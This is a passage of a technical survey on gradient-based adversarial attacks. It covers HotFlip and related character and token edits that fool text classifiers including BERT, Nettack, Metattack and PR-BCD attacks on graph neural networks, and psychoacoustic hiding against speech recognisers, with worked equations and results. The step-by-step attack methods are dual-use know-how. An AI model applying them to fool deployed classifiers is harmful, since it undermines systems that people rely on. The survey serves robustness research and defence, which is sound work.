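Ebrahimi (2018), in *Robustness of Neural Networks for Discrete Input*, a dissertation that extends the HotFlip work, explains why the loss has a slope even for a letter that isn't in the text. The classifier first converts each character to an embedding, a short list of numbers learned in training, by multiplying the character's one-hot vector by a table of all the embeddings, which picks out one row. If g is the gradient with respect to the embedding at some position, and e_a and e_b are the rows for a and b, then the estimate above equals g · (e_b − e_a). The backward pass therefore only has to reach the embedding, and the slope for any absent letter is the dot product of g and that letter's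 row.

For a toy example, let the text be the single word "map" and the alphabet a, m, o and p. These slopes are invented:

| Symbol | Position 1 (now m) | Position 2 (now a) | Position 3 (now p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| m | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| o | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| p | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |

The table gives scores for nine substitutions. Replacing the a with an o has the largest estimated gain, 0.9 − (−0.2) = 1.1, but it spells "mop". Ebrahimi and colleagues reject any change that produces a word already in the vocabulary, because it is more likely to alter the meaning. An o in the first position has the next largest slope, 0.8, but the m already there has a slope of 0.4, so the gain is only 0.4. Putting an o in the third position gains 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8, so the attacker writes "mao".

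These estimates assume that the loss changes at a constant rate over the whole step from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi checked them on a character-level translation model by changing one letter in every word of each German test sentence and comparing the estimated rise in loss with the true rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the estimates ordered the sentences perfectly and 0 that they didn't help to order them. The slopes are accurate enough to rank candidate changes roughly, but not to predict the effect of any one change.

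### Insertions, deletions and several edits together

An insertion pushes the later letters of a word one place to the right, so HotFlip treats it as a series of substitutions. Inserting an o into "map" to make "moap" replaces the a with an o, the p with an a, and the blank padding after the word with a p. With the slopes above, the first two substitutions contribute 1.1 and 0.5. If the third contributes 0.2, the total is 1.8. A deletion shifts the later letters to the left, so turning "map" into "mp" replaces the a with a p and the p with padding.

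Longer runs of substitutions add up more terms, which would favour edits near the start of long words, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by √(2N), the length of the vector for N substitutions. The insertion then scores 1.8/√6, or about 0.73, which is higher than the score for "mao" of 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. Ebrahimi later found that this correction made little difference in practice. *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (2018) adds a fourth edit, swapping two neighbouring letters, which amounts to two substitutions.

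Most texts need more than one edit to fool the classifier, so HotFlip combines edits using beam search, which speech recognisers also use to choose a transcript. With a beam width of 10, the attacker keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step. The attacker runs a forward and a backward pass on each text and uses the resulting gradients to estimate the effect of every possible next edit. The attacker then ranks the candidates from all ten texts together and keeps the best ten.

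The 2017 paper ranks a text by the sum of the estimates for its edits, each computed just before that edit. In the dissertation, Ebrahimi instead adds only the newest edit's estimate to the true loss of the text before that edit, so errors in earlier estimates don't accumulate.

### How much computation the gradient saves

An attacker without the gradient could run the same search by trying every change and measuring the loss. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70 symbols, a beam width of 10 and 8 edits, HotFlip needs about 10 × 8 = 80 forward passes and 80 backward passes, while trying every change takes about 10 × 8 × 200 × 70 = 1.12 million forward passes. Both counts are slightly too high because the search begins with one text rather than ten. Even if one gradient takes as much computation as five forward passes, HotFlip needs about 2,800 times less computation.

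Ebrahimi timed HotFlip with a beam width of 10 and the exhaustive search with a beam width of 5. The texts averaged 44 characters, and the alphabet had 80. Both searches eventually fooled the classifier on every text. The table gives the share of texts that needed each number of edits, with the average time per text.

| Search | One edit | Two edits | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 34% (0.11 s) | 29% (0.93 s) | 37% (2.7 s) |
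| Trying every change | 59% (10.3 s) | 29% (70.2 s) | 12% (705 s) |

On average, HotFlip was about 90 times faster. This speedup is smaller than expected from the number of passes, probably because a graphics card can run many forward passes at once. HotFlip also needed about one more edit per text. For at least a quarter of the texts, HotFlip's ranking missed a single-letter change that fooled the classifier.

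For short texts, using the gradient makes the attack faster than exhaustive search, but the edits are somewhat worse. Exhaustive search needs only the loss, which can be computed from the probability that the classifier gives the correct answer, so an outsider who receives scores could run it, given enough queries. Later work made both kinds of attack more efficient. Query-only attacks such as DeepWordBug first look for the words that matter most, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) describes DistFlip, a network trained to imitate HotFlip's choices.

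### The attack on news items

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on AG's News, a collection of news items in four equally sized classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They attacked a CharCNN-LSTM trained on 120,000 items. In this model, a convolutional network turns the letters of each word into a vector, and a recurrent network, the LSTM, then reads the word vectors in order. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters in an item.

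An attack succeeded only if the classifier assigned a wrong label with at least a set level of confidence. At 0.5, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. At 0.9, it still succeeded on more than 90% of the items, and Ebrahimi reports an average change of 5.28%. Sometimes changing one letter was enough. The classifier labeled an item about the hundredth birthday of Soweto, a South African township, as "World" with 57% confidence. Changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Human readers classified such altered items almost as well as the originals.

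About 80% of HotFlip's edits were substitutions, and deletions were twice as common as insertions. Ebrahimi also tested each kind of edit alone, on texts of up to 25 words that the classifier had labeled correctly. Substitutions fooled it on 99.4% of them, insertions on 82.9% and deletions on 79.3%. This order makes sense, because a substitution lets the attacker choose both the position and the new letter, while a deletion lets them choose only the position.

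Ebrahimi and colleagues compared HotFlip with Key*, an attacker that queries the classifier with random character changes, and HotFlip did far more damage. Key* extends an earlier attack, Key, which imitates typing errors by replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. In the dissertation, making as many random changes as HotFlip did fooled the classifier only 2.7% of the time at a confidence of 0.5. A beam search with random numbers in place of the slopes reached 6.2%. HotFlip's success therefore comes from the slopes rather than from the number of edits or the beam search.

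But Key* poorly represents attackers who lack the gradient. The exhaustive search in the timing experiment didn't use the gradient either, and it needed fewer edits than HotFlip. The comparison with Key* shows that carefully chosen letters do much more harm than random ones, and the gradient is one of several ways to choose them.

### Training on altered text

HotFlip is fast enough that Ebrahimi and colleagues could use it for adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples throughout training and adding them to the training data. They compared this method with training on Key*'s random changes and with an earlier method that adds noise to the embeddings. They then attacked each trained model with HotFlip, using only substitutions and counting any wrong answer as a success, regardless of the model's confidence.

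| Training | Error on unaltered text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With random changes (Key*) | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With HotFlip's substitutions | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random character changes hardly helped the classifier resist attack, presumably because random changes rarely include the harmful ones. Adding noise to the character embeddings during training helped more, although it moves them to points that match no real character. Training with HotFlip worked best and made the classifier slightly more accurate on ordinary text, but the attack still succeeded more than two-thirds of the time.

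Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to training the model against a cruder attack than the one used in the test. To save time in training, they computed the slopes once, on the original text, and made all the top-ranked substitutions together, changing up to 20% of the characters. This shortcut ignored how one substitution changes the effect of the next. The test attack used beam search and recomputed the slopes after each edit. Image classifiers had failed in the same way, because the strongest attacks are too slow to run throughout training.

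The test also left out insertions and deletions, which took too long to generate in training, so the 69% may understate what a full attack could do. Guarantees are still rare, even against attacks of one or two edits. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained a convolutional classifier for AG's News. They could prove that its correct answer would survive any single edit for only 38.80% of items, and any two edits for 13.93%.

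### Why one letter matters so much

Ebrahimi and colleagues trace the weakness to the way a character-level model handles unfamiliar words. A word-level classifier looks up each word's vector in a table and gives every word missing from the table the same vector. A character-level classifier computes a vector from the letters, even if they don't spell a real word. A misspelled word can therefore get a vector close to that of an unrelated word, and the rest of the network then treats it much like that word.

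Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at which words had vectors nearest to those of some altered words. For "loral", made from "local", the nearest were "moral" and "coral". For "pas!t", made from "past", they were "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". They picked examples where the original word was no longer among the five nearest, so the list illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. The measurements in Ebrahimi's dissertation are better evidence. Edits chosen by HotFlip moved a word's vector much further than random edits did. Deletions tended to do less harm, because the shortened word often kept its beginning or its tense. For example, the nearest words to "actr" were "act", "acting" and "actress".

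Character-level models can be vulnerable to these attacks and still tolerate ordinary typing errors. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) gave the same training to a character-level model and three subword models, which read text in pieces that are often several letters long. When they replaced each character at random with a probability of 10%, the character-level model kept 70% of its sentence-similarity score, while the subword models kept between 49% and 55%. The classifier that HotFlip attacked also withstood nearly all random changes, but it failed on a few well-chosen ones.

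### Replacing whole words

The same formula works for a classifier that reads words. Each word has a one-hot vector over the vocabulary, and the attacker scores a replacement by the difference between the slopes for the new and old words. Keeping the meaning is harder with words than with characters. A reader can still recognize "mooP" as "mood", but changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes the correct answer, so the classifier should change its answer too.

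To test this, Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a convolutional classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed a replacement only if the two words were the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means that the two vectors point the same way). They also excluded very common words, such as "the", and different forms of the same word. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a sarcastic remark about a film's title changed the label from negative to positive.

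Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples are less of a threat to word-level models, which holds for attacks that follow these rules. The gradient ranked every word in the vocabulary, but the rules excluded nearly all the candidate words. A looser definition of "same meaning" would have allowed more of them.

### From characters to subword tokens

BERT and most later language models use a program called a tokeniser to split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token and a rare word several. The model's input has a one-hot entry, and therefore a slope, for each vocabulary token at each position, but not for the letters inside a token.

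Changing a letter can also change how the tokenizer splits a word. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "boston", which is a single token for BERT. Changing the t to an f produces "bosfon", which BERT splits into three tokens, "bo", "sf" and "on", so every later token shifts by two positions. HotFlip uses the difference between two partial derivatives to score a swap of one symbol for another at a fixed position, so it can't score an edit that replaces one token with three.

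Tao and colleagues compared five families of tokenisers and found that a single character edit changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word changed only 1.0 to 1.7. How a misspelled word is split depends on the tokeniser. According to *TokSuite* (2025), "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro" in a multilingual version of BERT, but "do", "ct" and "ro" in Llama 3.2. An attacker would therefore need to know the target's tokeniser to predict what tokens the model will receive. Some researchers have built models that don't use tokens. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that a model that reads text as an image lost much less accuracy to typing errors than BERT did, though it was harder to train and less accurate on clean English.

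Attackers can still apply HotFlip's formula to the tokens themselves. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this on six small language models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). At each randomly chosen position, they used the gradients to shortlist 50 replacement tokens, tried all 50, and kept the most damaging one if it raised the loss. These replacements disrupted all six models more than random tokens in the same positions did. Trying every token on the shortlist corrects some of the error in the gradient estimates and takes far fewer passes through the model than trying the whole vocabulary. But a replacement token may be a completely different word, whereas HotFlip made small misspellings.

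Liu and colleagues designed their attack, CWBA, to keep the misspellings. It uses the gradient to find the words that most affect the classifier's output and splits each into at least three tokens, even if the tokeniser would have left it whole. It keeps the first and last tokens and searches for replacements for the others. During the search, each replaceable token is a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The weights can change smoothly, so ordinary gradient descent works on them. Two extra terms in the loss favour tokens that look like the originals and have the same length. In one example, changing "economy" to "econ0my", with a zero for the second o, made the classifier label a business story as science and technology.

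On AG's News, CWBA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.2%, with an average of about 17 character edits per item. When Liu and colleagues picked the words to attack at random instead of by gradient, accuracy fell only to 54.2%, so gradients were still useful for finding where to attack. They were less reliable for scoring the finished text, because the attack optimises one sequence of tokens but the tokeniser may turn the resulting letters into a different one. The two differed for 31.2% of the attacked words, although this caused only about 3% of attacks to fail.

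By 2024, gradient attacks on text had lost their main advantage, speed. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, an attack that only queries the model. In its tests, Charmer fooled BERT on AG's News more often than the gradient-based attack CWBA did, with fewer edits and in less time.

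## Attacks on graph neural networks through gradients and surrogate models

An attacker can only add or remove whole links. Nettack, an early and widely used attack on graph neural networks, therefore replaces the target with a model simple enough for the attacker to compute the exact effect of each change. Other attacks let links take fractional values during the search so that they can follow the gradient. Both approaches exploit these networks' tendency to classify a node partly by its neighbours.

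### How one node changes another's label

The usual target is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in 2016. A two-layer GCN computes

Z = softmax(Â · ReLU(Â X W₁) · W₂)

X is the feature matrix, W₁ and W₂ hold the parameters, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The softmax turns each node's final scores into class probabilities, which form one row of Z. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ to raise the probability of the correct class for the labelled nodes.

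To build the matrix Â, we take the adjacency matrix, link every node to itself, and divide the entry for nodes u and v by √(dᵤdᵥ), where dᵤ is the number of links u has, including the one to itself. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers. The network does this twice, so its prediction for a node depends on every node up to two links away.

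One round of plain averaging shows how an attacker can use this. Suppose each node has a single score, and the network assigns class A if the average over the node and its neighbours is positive and class B if it is negative. The target and its only neighbour each score 0.2, so the average is 0.2 and the target is assigned class A. The attacker then links the target to a node that scores −1.0. The average becomes (0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/3 = −0.2, and the label changes to B, although the target's own score has not changed. A target with more neighbours is harder to relabel. If it had nine neighbours scoring 0.2, one such link would lower the average only to 0.09, and the attacker would need three links to make it negative.

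With two rounds of averaging, the attacker can lower the target's score without changing the target's own links. If the attacker links the −1.0 node to the target's neighbour instead, the neighbour's score falls to −0.2 in the first round while the target's stays at 0.2. In the second round, the target averages the two and drops to 0. A direct link would have lowered the target's score to about −0.13 after two rounds, so the indirect link works but has a smaller effect.

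### Nettack

Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack to get one chosen node misclassified. The attacker can change the features only of certain "attacker nodes", and can add or remove only links that touch one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the target is not among the attacker nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks several accounts to change how the network classifies one they don't control. In the main experiments, the budget for changed links and features was the target's number of links plus two.

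Ideally, the attacker would retrain the target model on every possible altered graph and keep the most damaging one, but there are far too many. Nettack instead trains one surrogate on the unaltered graph and then leaves its parameters alone. The surrogate is a GCN without the ReLU, which lets the two parameter matrices merge into a single matrix W:

Z′ = softmax(Â² X W)

The softmax shifts all of a node's log-probabilities by the same amount, so it has no effect on the differences between classes, and Nettack drops it too. The loss for target v is then the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the original class c₀:

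max over c ≠ c₀ of [Â²XW]ᵥ,c − [Â²XW]ᵥ,c₀

When this is positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

At each step, Nettack lists the changes that the budget and the choice of attacker nodes permit, leaving out any that fail its statistical tests for unnoticeable change. It then scores each link change on the list by computing the surrogate's exact loss after that change. Adding or removing a link has no effect on XW, so only the target's row of Â² needs updating. Most of that row is zero, because only nodes within two links of the target can have nonzero entries. Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time.

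Features are simpler still. Once the strongest wrong class c is fixed, the loss is linear in X, so its slope is the same however far a feature moves. For feature i of node u, the slope is

[Â²]ᵥ,ᵤ · (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,c₀)

and this is exactly how much the gap between the two classes changes when the feature goes from 0 to 1. Nettack compares the best link with the best feature, makes whichever change gives the higher loss, and starts again from the altered graph until it has spent the budget. This greedy search is fast, but it can miss two changes that are harmful only in combination. Finally, the researchers train a new target model on the altered graph to see whether the attack survives.

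*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* (Sun, Dou and colleagues, 2018) and *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) classify Nettack as a gradient attack, but Zügner and colleagues presented it as an alternative to gradient methods. The algorithm uses gradients to choose features, and ordinary training of the surrogate also uses them, but it scores links by computing the loss after each flip. It never uses the target model's own gradient, which is the most important point for the question of access, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) accordingly lists it as a grey-box attack. An attacker without the training labels would need another method, such as reinforcement learning from the target model's outputs.

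### How well Nettack works

Zügner and colleagues tested the attack on two networks of scientific papers, Cora-ML (2,810 papers and 7,981 links) and Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links), and on PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links. For each of five random splits of the data, they attacked 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly. They chose the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 others at random. The table gives the share of target nodes that a GCN classified correctly after training on the altered graph.

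| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient-sign method | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random links | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The gradient-sign method, which the researchers adapted to make whole rather than fractional changes, did nearly as well as Nettack on the two citation networks. On PolBlogs it did much worse, and did less damage than linking the target to random nodes of a different class. The benefit of Nettack's exact scoring therefore depends heavily on the graph.

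Although the budget is small compared with the whole graph, it can exceed the target's number of links. A paper with three links, for example, could receive five changes. Nettack often needed fewer changes than the budget allowed. On Cora-ML, it needed about three on average to make the surrogate misclassify the target. Nodes with more than 100 links were only slightly harder to attack, but their budgets were also much larger. The GCN's accuracy on these nodes fell from 100% to 5%.

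Influencer attacks used five random neighbours of the target as attacker nodes. They were far weaker, as expected from the averaging example, and barely affected the GCN on PolBlogs.

The altered graphs also fooled models that work differently from the surrogate. Zügner and colleagues trained a Column Network, which also combines information from neighbours, and DeepWalk, which learns a vector for each node from random walks over the links, without using features or labels. On Cora-ML, direct attacks reduced the Column Network's accuracy on the targets from 0.84 to 0.17 and DeepWalk's from 0.82 to 0.02. The weakest result was on PolBlogs, where the Column Network's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.47.

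Attacks transfer less reliably to classifiers that are less similar to a GCN. *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (2019) uses a Facebook network to compare Nettack with another attack. Nettack was stronger against a GCN, but the other attack did much better against older methods that spread labels along the links. Against those methods, Nettack achieved a false negative rate (the share of positive targets that the classifier labels negative) of at most 0.33.

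In another test on Cora-ML, the attacker saw only part of the graph. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack the target's neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on until it had the desired share of the nodes. Nettack trained its surrogate and chose its changes on this part, and the researchers then made the same changes in the full graph and trained a GCN on it. With 10% of the graph, direct attacks still did serious damage, though they needed more changes than with the full graph. Influencer attacks needed 75% of the graph, and also more changes. A GCN's prediction depends only on nodes within two links of the target, and the attacker received the closest nodes first, which helps explain why direct attacks worked with so little of the graph. An attacker who saw a random tenth of the graph might do much worse.

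### When the slope misleads

The averaging example also shows why the gradient is a poor guide to whole links. To get a slope, we let the new link have a weight w anywhere between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The target's average is then

(0.4 − w)/(2 + w)

At w = 0 the slope is −0.6, so the gradient predicts that adding the link will lower the average by 0.6. The true drop is 0.4, because the slope flattens to about −0.27 by the time the link is complete.

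The gradient has the right sign in this example, but it may not with two rounds of averaging. Suppose the −1.0 node already has nine neighbours, each scoring 0.9. If it is linked to the target, its own score pulls the target down in the first round, but by the second round it has averaged with its neighbours and pulls the target up. At w = 0 the downward pull is stronger, and the slope is −0.045. But the downward pull weakens faster as w grows, and the complete link raises the target's score from 0.2 to about 0.22, so an attacker who relied on the slope would help the classifier.

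Zügner and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They plotted the gradient for entries of the adjacency matrix against the true change in loss when each entry was flipped. The gradient was often a poor estimate, and for some links it had the wrong sign. They did not report how often that happened, but they thought this mismatch was why the gradient-sign method did worse than Nettack.

*Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) offers one remedy, which is to average the slope at several points along the flip, using evenly spaced link weights between 0 and 1. In the one-round example, measuring at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives −0.36, much closer to the true −0.4 than the original −0.6. Doing this for every pair of nodes would take too long, so the attack shortlists links by their ordinary gradient and averages only for those. It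 can therefore still miss a harmful link that the ordinary gradient ranks too low.

Liu and colleagues identify a second source of error, the surrogate itself. When they retrained it 500 times from different random starting parameters, the gradient for one link averaged about 0.007 and for another about 0.004. The ranges overlapped, so a single surrogate could rank the two links in the wrong order. Averaging over many surrogates would help but takes a lot of computation. Their attack changes one link at a time, so they instead add part of the previous step's gradient to the new one.

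### Gradient descent on fractional links

If a single long step is the problem, an attacker can take many short ones, as projected gradient descent does on audio. Xu, Chen and colleagues did this in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (2019). They gave each pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1 that sets how far to flip the link between them. The pair's entry in the adjacency matrix becomes s if the nodes are not linked and 1 − s if they are. All the numbers start small and change together, and the attack recomputes the gradient after every step.

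A step may push the numbers outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their sum exceed the budget. The attack then projects them back by subtracting the same amount μ from every number and clipping the results to the permitted range. Suppose the budget is one flip and a step produces 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, which sum to 1.8. Subtracting 0.3 gives 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and clipping the last to 0 brings the sum to exactly 1. In a real graph, the attack finds μ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

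The attacker must finally convert the fractional values of s into whole link flips. The method treats each s as the probability of flipping that link and draws 20 random sets of flips. It discards any set that exceeds the budget and keeps the most damaging of the rest. In the example, it would flip only the first link in 36% of draws and only the second in 16%. In another 24%, it would flip both and have to discard the draw.

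Xu and colleagues assumed a white-box attacker. They added or removed links, with the total number of changes capped at 5% of the graph's original link count, and measured the share of test nodes that a GCN with fixed parameters misclassified.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Remove links within classes, add links between them | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Steepest link, one at a time | 25.2% | 34.6% |
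| Projected gradient descent, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, margin loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

The third row is the fairest comparison, because that attack also uses gradients on the same fixed network but changes one whole link at a time. Letting all the links vary together raised the error by about one and a half to three percentage points. These errors are much lower than Nettack's, but the tasks differ because Nettack uses an entire budget on one node, whereas this attack spreads a shared budget over the whole graph.

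Xu and colleagues also tried a version of the attack for a network that retrains. The attack alternates between changing the links to make the classifier worse and updating the parameters to make it better. Misclassification on Cora reached 30.8%, but they warned that the retraining procedure may have produced poor parameters, which would exaggerate the attack's effect.

### Metattack

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) accounts for retraining more directly. Its attack, usually called Metattack, changes the graph before training to lower the model's accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes. Like Nettack, it is a grey-box attack that uses a linear surrogate, but its surrogate includes the softmax.

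A link affects the trained model in two ways. It changes the input to the finished network, and it also changes what parameters training produces. If L is the attacker's loss, G the graph and θ the parameters after training, the full gradient has a term for each:

dL/dG = ∂L/∂G + (∂L/∂θ) · (dθ/dG)

The second term is harder to compute. Training is a sequence of small updates, each of which depends on the graph and the previous parameters, so the attacker can backpropagate through the whole sequence. A simple example has one parameter θ and one data value a. Training starts at θ = 0 and moves θ halfway towards a at each step. After two steps θ is 0.75a, so dθ/da is 0.75, and raising a by 0.1 raises the trained parameter by 0.075. Metattack does the same calculation through 100 training steps of its surrogate model. Zügner and Günnemann call the result a meta-gradient because it is taken with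 respect to the graph, which stays fixed during training.

The attack uses the meta-gradient to score every pair of nodes, reversing the sign for pairs that are already linked because the only possible change there is to remove the link. It then adds or removes the link between the highest-scoring pair that the constraints allow, retrains the surrogate from a new random initialization, and repeats. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the links takes about 400 rounds.

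The attacker doesn't know the true labels of the nodes they want misclassified. In Meta-Self, the strongest version of the attack, the surrogate first predicts those labels, and the attack then raises the loss measured against the predictions. The table shows how often a GCN misclassified unlabelled nodes after training on graphs with 5% of their links changed.

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
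|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| Remove links within classes, add links between them | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| Gradient that ignores training | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
| Nettack on randomly chosen nodes | – | 31.9% | – |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |

Nettack was too slow to finish on the other two graphs. On Citeseer, the GCN trained on Meta-Self's graph did worse than a simple classifier that used only the words in each paper, not the links.

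Each gradient works best in the setting for which the attacker computed it. The attack in the third row leaves out the gradient's second term by holding the trained parameters fixed, and it had almost no effect once the network was retrained. Xu and colleagues found the reverse order on a fixed network, where choosing the steepest link one at a time gave 25.2% on Cora and Meta-Self gave 22.7%.

A further experiment supports this explanation. Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML, then trained a network on each version of the graph and tested both networks on both versions. The network trained on the original graph lost only two percentage points on the altered one (83% accuracy instead of 85%). The network trained on the altered graph had an accuracy of only about half, even on the original links, so the attack does nearly all its damage by steering training towards bad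 parameters.

The reason particular links are so harmful is less clear. About 80% of the changes on Cora-ML were additions, mostly between nodes of different classes. The simple attack in the table's second row makes the same kind of changes with access to every true label, but does far less damage.

Metattack also depends more on access to the whole graph than Nettack's direct attack does. Zügner and Günnemann gave it access to only 30% of the nodes and let it change 10% of the links. A GCN's error rose from 16.6% to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer it went from 28.5% to 28.7%, which is well within the margin of error. The Column Network's error on Citeseer did rise, from 28.3% to 31.4%.

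Researchers still use both attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies them to language models that take a graph as part of their input, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes Nettack among the attacks it compares.

### PR-BCD and larger graphs

All the global attacks above store a number for every pair of nodes, so their memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. Zügner and Günnemann put the limit for Metattack at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. PubMed, a network of 19,717 medical papers, has 194 million pairs, and Geisler and colleagues report that an attack on its full adjacency matrix takes about 20 GB of memory. For the largest graph they studied, with 111 million papers, the matrix alone would take up 49 million GB.

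Their method, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), runs Xu and colleagues' attack on a small random block of pairs at a time. It computes the gradient only for the pairs in that block, updates their flip probabilities and projects them back to the budget. It then drops at least half of the block, starting with pairs whose probability has fallen to zero, keeps the promising ones, and fills the gaps with new random pairs. After a set number of rounds it stops drawing new pairs, refines the probabilities of those that remain, and samples whole flips from them. The extra memory depends on the block's size, not on the number of possible links.

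On a large graph, PR-BCD never examines most of the pairs of nodes. This is not a serious flaw, because many different links do similar damage. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 10% of the links, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, while full projected gradient descent lowered it to 66.2%. Block size matters more on larger graphs, where Geisler and colleagues found that additional rounds can make up for a small block.

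Geisler and colleagues also found a fault in the loss that most earlier attacks used. When an attacker raises the average cross-entropy over all nodes, the steepest gains come from nodes that the network already misclassifies, so the attack uses much of its budget on them. On large graphs, the loss often rose while the accuracy stayed the same. They replaced this loss with the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one. This function is steepest where the two classes are nearly tied and almost flat elsewhere, which directs the attack to nodes whose predicted label is close to changing. On common datasets, better losses of this kind doubled the attack's strength.

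These changes made it possible to run gradient attacks on graphs of a realistic size. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the links lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a model that ignores links. On the graph of 111 million papers, Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo, a network designed for very large graphs. They targeted single nodes and succeeded about 90% of the time when the number of changed links was limited to a quarter of the target's links. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) later used PR-BCD against a defended network on a graph of 169,000 nodes, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extended it to attacks that take retraining into account.

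In Geisler and colleagues' tests on single nodes of Cora-ML, PR-BCD was also slightly stronger than Nettack for every network and budget. So gradient attacks on graphs can still work despite the mismatch between slope and true loss, provided the attacker takes many small steps. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method, because PR-BCD used the target model's gradient while Nettack had only a surrogate.

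A second comparison helps to separate the effect of the search from that of the gradient's source. SGA, an attack by Li and colleagues, takes its gradients from a simplified network that, with two layers, is identical to Nettack's surrogate. Geisler and colleagues ran PR-BCD and SGA on Cora-ML against a GCN and against a simplified network of the same kind as SGA's surrogate, keeping the parameters fixed. With a budget of half the target node's links, PR-BCD succeeded on 65% of nodes and SGA on 51% for the GCN, and on 57% and 43% for the simplified network. PR-BCD led by 14 points even when the surrogate matched the attacked model, which suggests that the lead came from the search, since SGA considers only links within a small part of the graph. With a budget equal to the node's links, PR-BCD still led by 14 points on the GCN but by only 2 on the simplified network, so using the attacked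 model's own gradient probably did help at that budget. When the GCN was retrained on the altered graph, its 14-point gap also shrank to 2, with PR-BCD at 97% and SGA at 95%.

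## Do the distance measures match what people notice?

Every attack described so far limits the size of its changes, on the assumption that people won't notice a small enough change. The usual measures of size are quick to compute, but each leaves out something that a person might notice.

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Peak decibels, or largest change per sample | How long the added sound lasts, its frequency, and whether the speech covers it |
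| Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) | Where the energy of the added sound falls in time and frequency |
| Edit distance | Whether a reader can see the edit, and whether it changes the meaning |
| Flipped links | How many links the node had, and whether its original class still fits |

### Hiding a sound under a louder one

A loud tone makes quieter tones near it in frequency inaudible, an effect called auditory masking. For example, a loud tone at 1,000 Hz raises the masking threshold at 1,100 Hz, which is the level a tone there must reach to be heard. MP3 files are small partly because the encoder discards detail below this threshold. An attacker can use the same thresholds to put the added sound where it can carry more energy without becoming more audible.

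Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, did this with full access to Kaldi, an open-source recogniser. They first computed the threshold for each short window and frequency of the original recording. The thresholds were not part of the loss. Instead, at every step of the attack, they scaled the gradient according to how far the change was below the threshold. Where the change had reached the threshold, the scaling factor was zero and that part of the sound was not updated further.

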